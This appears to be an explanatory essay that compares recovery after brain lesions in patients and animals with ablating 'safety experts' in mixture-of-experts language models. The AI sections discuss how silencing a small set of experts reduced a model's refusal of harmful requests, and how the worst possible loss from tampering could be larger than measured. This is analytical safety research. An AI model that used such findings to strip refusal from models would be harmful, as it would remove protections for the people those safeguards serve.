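# Recovery after brain lesions and the silencing of safety experts in mixture-of-experts models

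## What it means to silence a safety expert or damage a brain area

Neuroscientists have long learned what a brain area does by studying people who lost it to injury or disease. Researchers now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same way. They disable one part of a model, see which behaviour fails, and conclude that the part produced it. In both fields, other parts may take over the work of the missing one, and then the size of the failure no longer matches the missing part's importance.

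The neurological version goes back to the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca described a patient who permanently lost almost all ability to speak after damage to a fold near the front of the brain's left half. The patient's understanding of speech stayed largely intact. Patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, often spoke fluently but incoherently and understood poorly. From such cases, Carl Wernicke built a model of language as a combination of simpler processes. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) recounts this history. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, lesions long counted as the gold standard for showing that an area is necessary for an ability.

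In mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models, a small component called the router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-MoE, a model from Alibaba, reduced the rate at which it refused harmful requests by 22%. The paper concludes that the model's safety depends heavily on a small subset of its experts. An expert counts as a safety expert if removing it lowers refusal of harmful requests more than removing comparable experts does.

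If removing an expert has no effect, the expert may have done nothing, or it may have done a great deal that another expert now does. Kurt Goldstein, a German neurologist who treated brain-injured veterans of the First World War, pressed a related point against his own teacher Wernicke. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, restates it for modern brain science: locating the damage that causes a symptom does not locate a function. A deficit reflects how the remaining brain performs, just as the refusal rate of a model with twelve experts missing reflects how the other 6,132 perform.

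### The mixture-of-experts layer

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer of an ordinary model contains one feed-forward network, a block of computation that every token passes through. An MoE layer puts many smaller or equal-sized networks in its place and runs only a few of them for any one token. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token on its way into the layer, the experts' combined output is

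y(x) = Σ w_i(x) f_i(x), summed over the selected experts i.

Here f_i(x) is the output of expert i and w_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The router is usually simple. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard form in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. One matrix multiplication turns x into a score for every expert, top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and a softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one. The model never computes the outputs of the other experts. The layer then adds y(x) to x, so it still passes x on even when an expert that should have processed the token adds nothing.

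The four open models that Yoon and colleagues studied give an idea of the numbers involved.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts used per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |

The last column refers to shared experts, which some MoE models have. These experts process every token regardless of the router's scores, and the layer adds their outputs to the sum above. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) adopted them in *DeepSeekMoE* so that common knowledge could be stored in one place and the routed experts could specialise. Designs without shared experts are still in use, and *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats them as the special case with zero shared experts.

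Shared and routed experts differ greatly in how replaceable they are. Dai and colleagues switched off the single shared expert in each layer of a small model and let the router pick one extra routed expert instead, which kept the amount of computation the same. The model's average error in predicting text rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This was worse than the 2.060 scored by an intact ordinary model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same text.

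Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, at one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, swapped the eight selected routed experts for other sets of eight drawn from the 32 with the highest scores. At the final layer, for 78.7% of tokens, the alternative sets gave the right next token an average probability above 90%, and the router's own choice was within 0.2 percentage points of the best set tried. For another 6.9% of tokens, the alternatives averaged 50% or less, and the choice of experts mattered much more: the router's set gave the right token a probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. The test is mild because an alternative set could share experts with the original. It also covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether swapping experts would matter at the tokens where a model turns towards refusing.

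In substitution, the surviving experts immediately process tokens that a silenced expert would have processed. Whether the router picks a replacement depends on the silencing method. Masking stops the router from selecting the silenced expert, so it selects the next-ranked one instead. With zeroing, the router can still select the silenced expert, whose output is set to zero, so it picks no replacement.

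### Refusal and how judges score it

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share that receive an answer judged harmful. Measured loss is the fall in the refusal rate, or the rise in the harmful compliance rate, after a specified removal.

These two versions of measured loss can disagree because a model has more than two ways to respond. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Safe compliance includes an answer that engages with a harmful question and corrects its premise. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in several wordings. Google's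 Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the English originals and gave harmful answers to 14.9%. When the same requests were in Chinese, it refused only 58.6%, but harmful answers also fell, to 7.8%. Counting refusals alone would have suggested a loss of safety of nearly 13 points. Translating requests is different from silencing experts, but a drop in refusals after silencing need not mean an equal rise in harmful answers either. A model with missing experts can also produce muddled text that neither refuses nor helps.

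Thousands of responses are too many to read by hand, so a second language model usually acts as the judge, labeling each response after reading it alongside the request. Zhou and colleagues had their judge label separately whether each response declined the request and whether it contained usable harmful content, then compared its labels with a human annotator's on 185 responses. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for refusal and 0.86 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A crude detector that searched for set phrases missed most of the harmful answers.

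In other studies, harm has been much harder to score than refusal. The two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used ranked models almost identically on refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but agreed poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). On one benchmark, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with extra judges matching the main one on 94% to 95% of refusal labels and 85% to 91% of compliance labels. Both studies measured agreement on refusal using harmless requests, where a refusal may be easier to spot. Judges' performance also varies by subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they did better on explicit violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

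Using the same judge before and after silencing removes part of this problem, since a judge that is always too strict is too strict both times. But Al Hasan and Biswas found that their judges disagreed mainly over half-refusals, which open with a disclaimer and then give some help, and a partly damaged model might well produce more of those. Judges can also leave items unscored. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a Brazilian language model, reports that its judge did not score two of six safety items whatever the response contained, which changes the denominator unless the experimenter counts the unscored items.

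Refusal rates also depend on how requests are worded. Zhou and colleagues found that between 5% and 13% of requests that were safe in their original wording drew a harmful answer in at least one other wording. Testing only one wording per request therefore overstates how reliably a model refuses, even when the model is intact.

### The forms that recovery takes

A person may regain an ability after brain damage for several different reasons. One is redundancy, which means that more than one part can do the same job. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person lifting a cup with both hands when one would do. If the brain area that moves one hand fails, the person can still hold the cup with the other.

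Degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to produce the same function. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* that most people can read a familiar word aloud either by recognising it whole or by working out the sounds from the spelling, and someone who loses one route can use the other. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* describes a brain-scanning study that found four patterns of activity among healthy people reading words aloud. The four groups performed equally well.

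Unmasking is the appearance of a capacity that was already present but hidden while the damaged part still worked. De Wit and Matheson cite a possible example that involved no brain damage. Sighted volunteers wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days, after which magnetic stimulation showed that their visual cortex had become involved in touch. Five days seems too short to build a new pathway, which favours unmasking, though that much practice could also have strengthened existing connections.

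Reorganisation is a lasting change in which surviving tissue takes on a function it did not have. Slow-growing brain tumours give the clearest examples. Frisch notes that such a tumour can reach several centimetres with little loss of ability, and that the first sign of it can be a seizure. Functions as basic as movement seem to shift elsewhere in the brain as the tumour grows, and they may largely survive when a surgeon removes it.

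Compensation means succeeding at a task in a different way than before the damage. A stroke patient who cannot move a glass with the right arm moves it with the left. In *How deep is your recovery?*, Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026) argue that whether this counts as compensation depends entirely on how the task is defined. The patient has recovered if the task is to move the glass, but has compensated if the task is to move it with the right arm. A patient who reaches by bending the trunk forward because the elbow will not straighten has recovered at the level of the hand and compensated at the level of the joints. Similarly, a model that refuses as often as before, but with other experts producing the refusals, has recovered at the level of behaviour and compensated at the level of its parts.

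Some recovery happens without another brain area taking over the lost function. In diaschisis, intact areas lose function because an area connected with them is damaged. When diaschisis fades, those areas resume their old work. A patient whose arm hangs limp the day after a stroke may move it some days later without having relearned anything. An observer would find this recovery hard to distinguish from the other early changes that *Training modalities in robot-mediated upper limb rehabilitation in stroke* lists alongside diaschisis, which are reduced swelling and the rescue of starved tissue at the edge of the injury.

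De Wit and Matheson doubt two of the popular explanations. If an area takes on a new function through reorganisation, it should lose some of its old one, but they find few reports of such losses in the literature on patients. Small losses in abilities that clinicians didn't think to test would be easy to miss. If recovery instead relies on spare tissue, it is odd that the brain left that tissue underused before the injury, since brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. They regard recovery as a prime example of degeneracy.

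The second doubt is weaker for MoE models. Dai and colleagues treat overlap between experts as a known defect of conventional designs. Tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts learn it. A running model cannot recover by reorganising, because its parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it. It could still recover through redundancy, degeneracy or unmasking, which would act immediately. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues make a similar distinction for the brain, where switching between two equally good systems could be instantaneous but switching to a less practised one requires relearning.

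### Three meanings of vulnerability

A claim that refusal is "vulnerable" to the loss of an expert can refer to any of three quantities. One is the expert's contribution: how much of the intact model's refusal runs through that expert while everything works. Another is surviving refusal, the refusal rate after the expert has gone. The last is the worst loss, meaning the largest fall in refusal that the removal of any set of a given size could cause. If R(A) is the refusal rate with the set of experts A silenced, and R(∅) the rate with none silenced, then

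measured loss: L(A) = R(∅) − R(A)

worst loss for m experts: W(m) = the largest L(A) over all sets A of m experts.

Contribution has no such formula in terms of R, because R(A) always describes a model in which the remaining experts could already respond to the loss.

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. Expert P handles nearly all of these refusals, and expert Q could handle them almost as well but is rarely used. When P is silenced, Q takes over and the model still refuses 93. The two-point loss badly understates P's contribution to the intact model, but 93 is exactly the number of refusals that survive the damage. Two points is also the worst loss from silencing one expert, as long as silencing any other expert wouldn't lower refusal more. If silencing both P and Q lowers refusal to 40, the worst loss for two experts is at least 55 points, even though silencing P alone loses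 two points and silencing Q alone loses none. Sajid, Parr and colleagues call this pattern superadditive, because joint damage causes a greater loss than the sum of the single injuries, and regard it as a mark of degeneracy in brains.

The opposite error is also possible. An expert might have no part in refusal but produce output that later layers need to make sense of a sentence. Silencing it would make the model ramble and lower the refusal rate by 25 points, to 70. That drop would affect anyone who uses the damaged model, but none of it would reflect the expert's own contribution to refusal.

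The 22% fall in refusal that *SAFEx* reports directly measures how much refusal survived the removal of one particular set of twelve experts. It is only a lower bound on the worst loss that removing twelve experts could cause, because 6,144 experts form about 6 × 10^36 different sets of twelve, too many to test. The figure alone doesn't show how much those twelve contributed to refusal in the intact model. An engineer whose server has lost an expert needs to know how much refusal survives, whereas someone concerned with deliberate tampering needs to know the worst loss.

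### Two hypotheses about measured loss

One hypothesis is that the measured loss of refusal understates how fragile refusal is, because the remaining experts partly compensate for the silenced one. The experiment then measures only the loss they don't make up for. If this is right, silencing the compensating experts as well should reduce refusal by far more than the sum of the separate losses, and silencing a single expert should reduce refusal more when the others are prevented from compensating.

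The opposing hypothesis is that the measured drop in refusal overstates how fragile it is. On this view, silencing an expert sends tokens to another expert that rarely processed such tokens in training, or gives later layers unfamiliar input. Refusal then suffers along with many other abilities, somewhat as intact brain areas fail in diaschisis. If so, silencing experts that are used equally often but have no link to safety should reduce refusal nearly as much, ordinary abilities should also decline, and a little retraining should restore refusal. Both hypotheses could hold in the same model, for different experts.

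## Recovery after permanent brain lesions

Silencing experiments usually measure a model's behavior immediately after the experts are removed. Neurologists and animal researchers can follow the same patient or monkey for months after the damage, and the measured loss often shrinks over that time. Estimates of how much the damaged area mattered may therefore differ greatly between the first week and the sixth month.

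### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, destroyed varying amounts of their cortex (the brain's outer layer) and counted their errors. The results appeared in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929). W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes a graph that sums them up, showing errors in mazes of three levels of difficulty after lesions of six sizes. Rats with larger lesions made more errors, and the effect was much stronger in the difficult mazes. The position of the lesion made little difference. Lashley also tested healthy rats, and took the ability to learn a maze as the measure of an animal's intelligence, as Gruevska (2022) recounts in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*

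Lashley drew two principles from this work. Mass action is the claim that the loss depends on how much tissue a lesion destroys. Equipotentiality is the claim that any part of an area can do the area's work as well as any other part. Lashley took equipotentiality so far that, according to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, he speculated that a surgeon could slice off the cortex, turn it through 180 degrees and let the cut fibres join up at random, with very little effect on behaviour. Sperry, who spent five years as a postdoctoral researcher under Lashley, believed instead that individual neurons and connections have specific jobs.

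The graph supports mass action much better than equipotentiality. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the memory of its own turns. If each of these depended on its own patch of cortex, and no patch could take over another's function, the graph would look much the same. A lesion anywhere would still take away one source of guidance, a larger lesion would take away several, and a hard maze would expose the loss sooner than an easy one. Lashley called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing" in notes quoted in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk, who repeated the experiments in 1931, doubted that learning a maze could stand for intelligence at all, as Gruevska describes.

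A refusal rate pooled over many kinds of harmful request has the same weakness as a maze score. If one expert mattered for requests about weapons and another for requests about fraud, silencing more experts would steadily lower the pooled rate, even though neither of the two could replace the other.

Later researchers still accepted that larger lesions cause larger losses. But they largely gave up the idea that cortex is interchangeable, because tests more specific than mazes showed that a lesion's position matters a great deal.

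### Motion perception and hand movement in monkeys

William Newsome and Edmond Paré (1988) used such a test in *A selective impairment of motion perception*. They studied the middle temporal area (MT), a small region of visual cortex whose neurons respond to movement. Rhesus monkeys watched a field of flickering dots in which some dots moved together and the rest moved at random, and reported the direction of the shared movement. Newsome and Paré measured how large a share of the dots had to move together for the monkeys to judge the direction. After they injected ibotenic acid, which kills neurons, into MT, the monkeys needed a far larger share, but their ability to see faint stationary stripes hardly changed. Equipotentiality across the visual cortex would predict no such difference.

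The deficit faded over the following weeks. An experimenter who first tested the monkeys then would have found little wrong and might have concluded that MT contributes little to seeing motion. The early test gives a much better idea of what MT contributes in the intact brain, while the late test shows what the rest of the brain can do without it. Neither test identifies the tissue responsible for the recovery, which could have been surviving neurons in MT or other areas that respond to motion.

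In 1996, Randolph Nudo and colleagues looked for the tissue responsible for the recovery of hand movement by mapping the cortex of squirrel monkeys before and after damage. Makin and Krakauer (2023) review these experiments in *Against cortical reorganisation*. The researchers trained the monkeys on a task that needed nimble fingers, then caused a small stroke in part of the hand area of the primary motor cortex, the strip of cortex most directly involved in controlling movement. They resumed intensive training five days later, and the monkeys regained their former dexterity about three to four weeks after the stroke. In three of the monkeys, the researchers had mapped the area before the stroke by passing small currents through an electrode and noting which body part moved. When they repeated the mapping after recovery, some sites next to the damage that had formerly moved the elbow or shoulder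 now moved the fingers or wrist.

This looks like a takeover, and many later authors cited it as one. But the same group had also studied monkeys that received no training after the stroke. Those monkeys recovered too, in about two months, while their maps changed in the opposite direction, with the finger area beside the damage shrinking and elbow and shoulder sites appearing in its place. In a later experiment with delayed training, the maps changed in a third way, and the monkeys recovered to a similar level.

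The hand can therefore recover without its map growing. Makin and Krakauer regard map changes as by-products of training that do nothing for recovery. They point out that when healthy animals learn a skill, the map expands and later contracts, yet the animals keep the skill. The monkey comparison only partly supports their view. The trained monkeys recovered in roughly half the time, and a growing map might have sped up recovery even if it wasn't necessary. The question remains open because the experiments used so few animals and studied training and no training separately.

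Brain scans of people also give little support to the idea that other brain areas take over the lost function. Makin and Krakauer cite two studies, at least one of which Krakauer co-authored, that followed stroke patients for a year, into the chronic stage. Hand function improved substantially, but there was no significant change in motor cortex activity while patients pressed keys with the affected hand, or in the correlations between motor areas at rest.

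Most patients do worse than Nudo's monkeys, whose strokes were small and deliberately placed. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring After Central Nervous System Injuries*, report that spontaneous recovery of movement usually levels off about six months after the injury, and that an estimated 55% to 75% of stroke survivors have lasting impairment of the affected limbs. In their account, the surrounding tissue compensates for a small lesion of the motor cortex, while after a large one the opposite hemisphere contributes more, partly through the roughly 15% of fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord that run down the same side of the body instead of crossing over. Recovery therefore depends on both the amount and the location of the damage, which is consistent with mass action but not with equipotentiality.

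### Language after stroke

Studies of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, have larger samples. Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery from aphasia in the first year after stroke*, tested 334 people within five days of a stroke in the left hemisphere. They found aphasia in 218 and tried to test those patients again after one month, three months and a year. They sorted the patients into 13 groups with similar patterns of damage and tracked nine aspects of speech and language separately.

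Patients with damage confined to the frontal lobe recovered well. This may surprise readers who learned about the frontal lobe from Broca's patient, who never regained the ability to speak. Even more surprisingly, most patients whose damage extended from the frontal lobe into the parietal or temporal lobes also recovered well. Moderate or severe problems usually persisted only after very extensive damage to the territory of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies most of the language areas, or to the temporal and parietal lobes together.

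Different aspects of language recovered at different rates. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the language network has more redundancy for some aspects than for others. This is plausible, but we can't tell from test scores alone whether recovery came from redundancy or from the fading of diaschisis, or whether a patient who finds a word again finds it in the same way as before.

Researchers have used brain imaging to look for areas that recovered patients use and healthy people do not, since those areas might have taken over from the damaged ones. *Neuroplasticity in post-stroke aphasia* (Wilson and Schneck, 2021), a systematic review of 86 imaging studies containing 561 relevant analyses, found strong support for only a few claims. People with aphasia activate the left hemisphere's language areas less than healthy people do, and those who activate them more tend to have better language.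 The evidence that patients make extra use of the matching areas on the right was modest and equivocal. The review found no compelling evidence that they recruit new areas elsewhere in the left hemisphere, or that the language network reorganises over time.

Reorganisation may still occur even though the evidence for it is weak, because many of the studies had problems that could hide a real change as easily as create a false one. But the results do count against a common view of aphasia, that the right hemisphere compensates by acquiring the ability to produce speech.

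The case for such a change should be stronger in children, whose brains are more plastic. Some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere around birth develop normal language, and scans show that they use areas on the right that mirror the usual language areas on the left. Makin and Krakauer reply that healthy people also use those right-hemisphere areas, but less strongly. They also cite evidence that damage to the right hemisphere around birth impairs language development, which suggests that the right side normally contributes to it. On their reading, the child's right hemisphere increases a contribution to language that it already made.

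### Why new activity is weak evidence of a new function

Small clinical studies have often relied on the assumption that active tissue must be doing the lost job. *A Narrative Review of Stroke of Cortical Hand Knob Area* describes a 2005 study of two patients who had lost the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. Their hand function improved over several months, scans showed activity in the sensory cortex, and the researchers attributed the recovery to neuroplasticity. The activity might have helped, but nobody had scanned the patients before their strokes, so it might also have been present already.

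Activity can also change because the patient performs the task differently. Someone who struggles to press a key may concentrate harder, tense other muscles or make more mistakes, and all of these affect a scan. Matching patients and healthy people on performance removes part of the problem, but the patient may still need more effort to reach the same score. *Avoiding Confounds* (2007) warned that functional imaging, used alone to study reorganisation after stroke, had "reached a near impasse".

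The method of analysis sometimes creates the appearance of a takeover. Researchers often map the hand in the sensory cortex by assigning each point to the finger that activates it most. In an experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, researchers blocked the nerve supply to the index finger with an anaesthetic and compared responses to the other four fingers. The thumb and middle finger appeared to have spread into the index finger's territory. But the researchers got a statistically identical map from scans taken before the anaesthetic when they left the index finger out of the comparison. The neighbouring fingers had been activating that territory all along, but the original map assigned it to the index finger because the index finger activated it most.

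MoE models choose experts through a similar competition. When an expert is masked, the selection rule picks the next-ranked one, so its selection doesn't show that it can perform the masked expert's function.

Activity may also have no effect on behaviour. In monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm, touching the face activated the arm's former territory, across a zone that *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* gives as 10 to 14 millimetres. For decades this was among the most striking evidence for large-scale reorganisation in adults. Makin and Krakauer trace the signal to the brainstem, where input from the face reaches the old hand pathway. When researchers inactivated that brainstem relay, touching the face no longer activated the hand territory. The territory also seems to have kept its original function. In a paralysed patient who had lost feeling in the hand,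 electrical stimulation of the hand area produced sensations only in the hand.

To show that a brain area has taken over a lost function, an experimenter has to disable that area after recovery and see whether the ability disappears again. In two monkeys that had recovered from the loss of the whole hand area, inactivating the rest of the primary motor cortex did not bring the deficit back.

### The dispute over reorganisation

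Makin and Krakauer argue that there is no distinct process of reorganisation by which cortex takes on a new function. They don't deny that patients recover or that connections change in strength. They set three conditions for calling a change reorganisation. The area must receive a new kind of input or, in the motor cortex, produce a new output. It must perform a computation that the same area does not perform in a typical brain. And the rest of the brain must use the result to guide behaviour.

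An experiment in mice shows why they think the usual examples fail. Each of a mouse's whiskers has its own cluster of cells in the sensory cortex, called a barrel. After a stroke destroyed one barrel, researchers looked for neighbouring cells that had switched to its whisker, but found no increase in the number of cells that responded to it. The change was instead unmasking followed by strengthening through use. Some neighbouring cells had responded to that whisker before the stroke, and these responded more strongly if the researchers plucked out all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it.

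The closest thing to a counterexample comes from ferrets that had surgery as newborns. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex contained patches of cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does. The ferrets could tell light from sound using the rewired pathway, and they largely lost the ability to detect light when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer object that detecting light doesn't require tuning to angles, so auditory cortex might have detected the light in the same way it ordinarily detects sound.

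This objection is fair, but the conditions are demanding. An opponent has to show that there is a new computation and that the animal's behaviour depends on that specific computation. Few lesion studies collect such evidence, so many neither prove reorganisation nor rule it out.

The defenders rely mainly on studies of people born blind. Hauptman, Liu and Bedny reply to Makin and Krakauer in *Built to Adapt* (2024) that the same cortical tissue can support very different functions depending on early experience. In people born blind, areas that normally process vision respond to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of mathematical problems. Magnetic stimulation of these areas causes errors in reading braille and producing verbs, and blind people with stronger activity there tend to understand sentences better. Responding to grammar is hard to describe as ordinary visual processing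 with a different input.

Makin and Krakauer had anticipated some of this. They note that magnetic stimulation spreads beyond its target, so the errors may come from disrupting other areas. They also find it suspicious that, in one braille study, disrupting the visual cortex did more harm than disrupting the touch area for the reading hand. If the visual cortex only helped with touch, it shouldn't matter more than the main touch area. The result is less strange if the visual cortex of blind readers contributes to language, as Hauptman and colleagues believe, but the stimulation may still have spread to other areas.

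Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, take a position between the two. They accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they don't think unmasking is enough to explain why parts of the visual cortex respond selectively to certain higher-order tasks, or respond more as those tasks become harder. Part of the dispute is about terminology, because they still use "reorganization" for changes in when an area becomes active and which networks it works with, without claiming that its basic computations have changed.

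Another part of the disagreement is about what counts as the starting point. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares resting scans of 30 blind adults, 50 sighted adults and 475 infants. In infants, the secondary visual areas were more strongly linked with the prefrontal cortex, which supports reasoning and planning, than with the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults have the same pattern, and sighted adults have the reverse. Both camps can cite these findings as support. The links that blind people rely on exist from the beginning, as Makin and Krakauer would expect, but the area's eventual role depends on experience, as Hauptman and colleagues argue.

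For adults with brain damage, the two sides disagree much less than their titles suggest. Hauptman and colleagues say that such drastic changes of function are possible only during development. If so, an adult who recovers from a stroke would depend mostly on capacities that the surviving tissue already had. Gao and colleagues describe nerve fibres that sprout new branches after injury, but a new branch in the spinal cord can carry an old command by another route without any area of cortex taking on a new function.

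Existing capacity may still need time and practice before it is useful. In *Sensory cortex lesion triggers compensatory neuronal plasticity*, Depner, Tziridis and colleagues (2014) found that gerbils could no longer tell two rapidly fluctuating tones apart after losing the auditory cortex on both sides at once. Gerbils that lost one side first and the other 15 training sessions later still could. If a backup had been ready from the start, both groups should have been able to tell the tones apart.

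De Wit and Matheson doubt that other brain areas take over lost functions, because patients so rarely seem to lose the host area's old function. They also cite several trials that reported a gain instead of a loss, in which stroke patients who received arm therapy also improved in language. Shared machinery for movement and language could explain this, as could the general benefits of intensive therapy.

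### Restored movement and changed movement

So far, "recovery" has mostly meant a better score on a task. *What do motor "recovery" and "compensation" mean in patients following stroke?* (Levin, Kleim and Wolf, 2009) argues that therapists and researchers had been using the word for several different things. It distinguishes three levels at which a patient can either regain what was lost or compensate for it.

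| Level | Recovery | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous tissue | Tissue regains a function that it lost after the injury | Tissue acquires a function that it did not have before |
| Movement | The patient moves in the same way as before the injury | The patient makes the old movement in a new way |
| Task | The patient succeeds with the usual limb | The patient succeeds with another limb or a substitute for it |

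A patient who leans forward to reach a cup because the elbow no longer straightens has recovered in the bottom row of the table but compensated in the middle row. A therapist who counts only the cups lifted in a minute will see the score improve and may not notice that the elbow is still just as stiff. Measuring joint movement would reveal the stiffness.

If another area really did take over a lost function, Levin and colleagues would classify that as compensation (top row), which may surprise readers who know the dispute over reorganisation. They use "recovery" to mean that the original tissue works again, for example because diaschisis has faded.

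The distinction matters for treatment because practice that rewards success on the task may teach a patient to lean forward more efficiently, leaving less reason to work on the elbow. It also affects how lesion studies should be interpreted. If an animal succeeds after the damage by using a different movement, its success is poor evidence that another brain area has taken over the lost area's function, because the new movement may not require that function.

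### Proportional recovery

Calculations of how much a patient's score has changed can mislead, even when researchers agree on the task and the scoring. The Fugl-Meyer scale, a widely used measure of arm impairment, has a maximum of 66 points. According to the proportional recovery rule, most patients regain about 70% of the points they were missing soon after the stroke. A patient who starts at 16 is missing 50 and should therefore gain about 35. Several studies reported that initial impairment explained more than 80% of the variation in recovery, and some reported more than 90%. These figures suggest that recovery follows a biological law and hardly depends on therapy.

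In *Recovery after stroke* (2019), Hope, Friston and colleagues challenged the figures. Let X be a patient's initial score and Y the final one, so that the gain is Y − X. The studies correlated this gain with the initial impairment, 66 − X, so X appears in both quantities. If a patient scores five points too low on the first test, both the impairment and the gain look five points larger. The two therefore tend to rise together even when the initial score does not predict the final one.

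The size of the effect follows from the usual formula for a correlation. If σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the initial and final scores, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

correlation of impairment with gain = (σ_X − ρσ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y).

Suppose the final scores are unrelated to the initial ones, so that ρ = 0. If the final scores vary half as much as the initial ones, the formula gives 0.89, and squaring it gives 80% of the variation "explained". If they vary a third as much, the result is 0.95, or 90%. These match the high published figures, even though the initial score in this example doesn't help predict a patient's final score.

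The ceiling of the scale makes this situation common. Nobody can score more than 66, so the final scores of patients who recover well vary little. For example, four patients might start at 10, 20, 40 and 50 and finish at 60, 64, 64 and 60. Their initial and final scores have a correlation of exactly zero. They regain 89%, 96%, 92% and 63% of the points they lacked, so the proportion is not fixed, yet the correlation between initial impairment and gain is 0.99.

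None of this proves that the rule is false. If every patient regained exactly 70%, the final scores would vary 0.3 times as much as the initial ones, ρ would be 1, and the formula would give a correlation of 1. With the same spread of scores but ρ = 0, it gives 0.96, so this correlation barely distinguishes a perfect rule from no relationship between initial and final scores. A better test would measure how well initial scores predict final scores, using a scale that can distinguish among good performers.

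Experiments on refusal can produce the same illusion. Suppose a researcher damages several models to different degrees, retrains them, and finds that they all refuse between 96% and 99% of harmful requests. The models that lost the most refusal will have regained the most, almost in proportion to the damage. That correlation would follow from the ceiling at 100%, and the researcher could not tell from it whether retraining had repaired the damaged mechanism or built a new one.

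## Temporary inactivation and second lesions in the brain

After a permanent lesion, the rest of the brain has weeks to adjust before the experimenter finishes testing, but temporary inactivation leaves it almost no time. The experimenter injects a drug that quietens neurons for a few hours, or uses light to control neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, and tests the animal straight away. Silencing an expert in a running model is much more like temporary inactivation than like a stroke. A sudden loss can exaggerate what a part contributes to the intact system, because it disturbs other parts that had adapted to the silenced one. It can also hide the contribution, because other parts sometimes compensate within minutes.

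### A skill that survives a lesion but not an injection

Rats can learn to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. With long practice, each rat settles on its own sequence of paw movements. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) destroyed the motor cortex of rats that had already learned the task. On their first day back, the rats made the same movements as before. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn such a sequence. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) found part of the reason. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, receives input from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Rats needed the input from the motor cortex to learn the skill but not to perform it, whereas silencing the input from the thalamus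 disrupted the skill even in trained rats.

Motor cortex therefore seems to train deeper structures, which can then perform the skill without it. Yet in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that trained rats' performance collapsed when motor cortex was temporarily silenced. They injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats and tested them an hour and a half later. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterward it pressed the lever as well as ever. The researchers estimated that the drug had directly affected much less tissue than the lesions destroyed, so the amount of cortex silenced does not explain why the injections did more harm.

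The same group found the same conflict in zebra finches, where they could look for its cause. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. Birds that lost Nif on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds with muscimol in Nif sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected between the two areas left the song unchanged.

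The lesioned birds had not sung on the first day, so nobody knew how their songs would have sounded then. To find out, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after little more than an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third.

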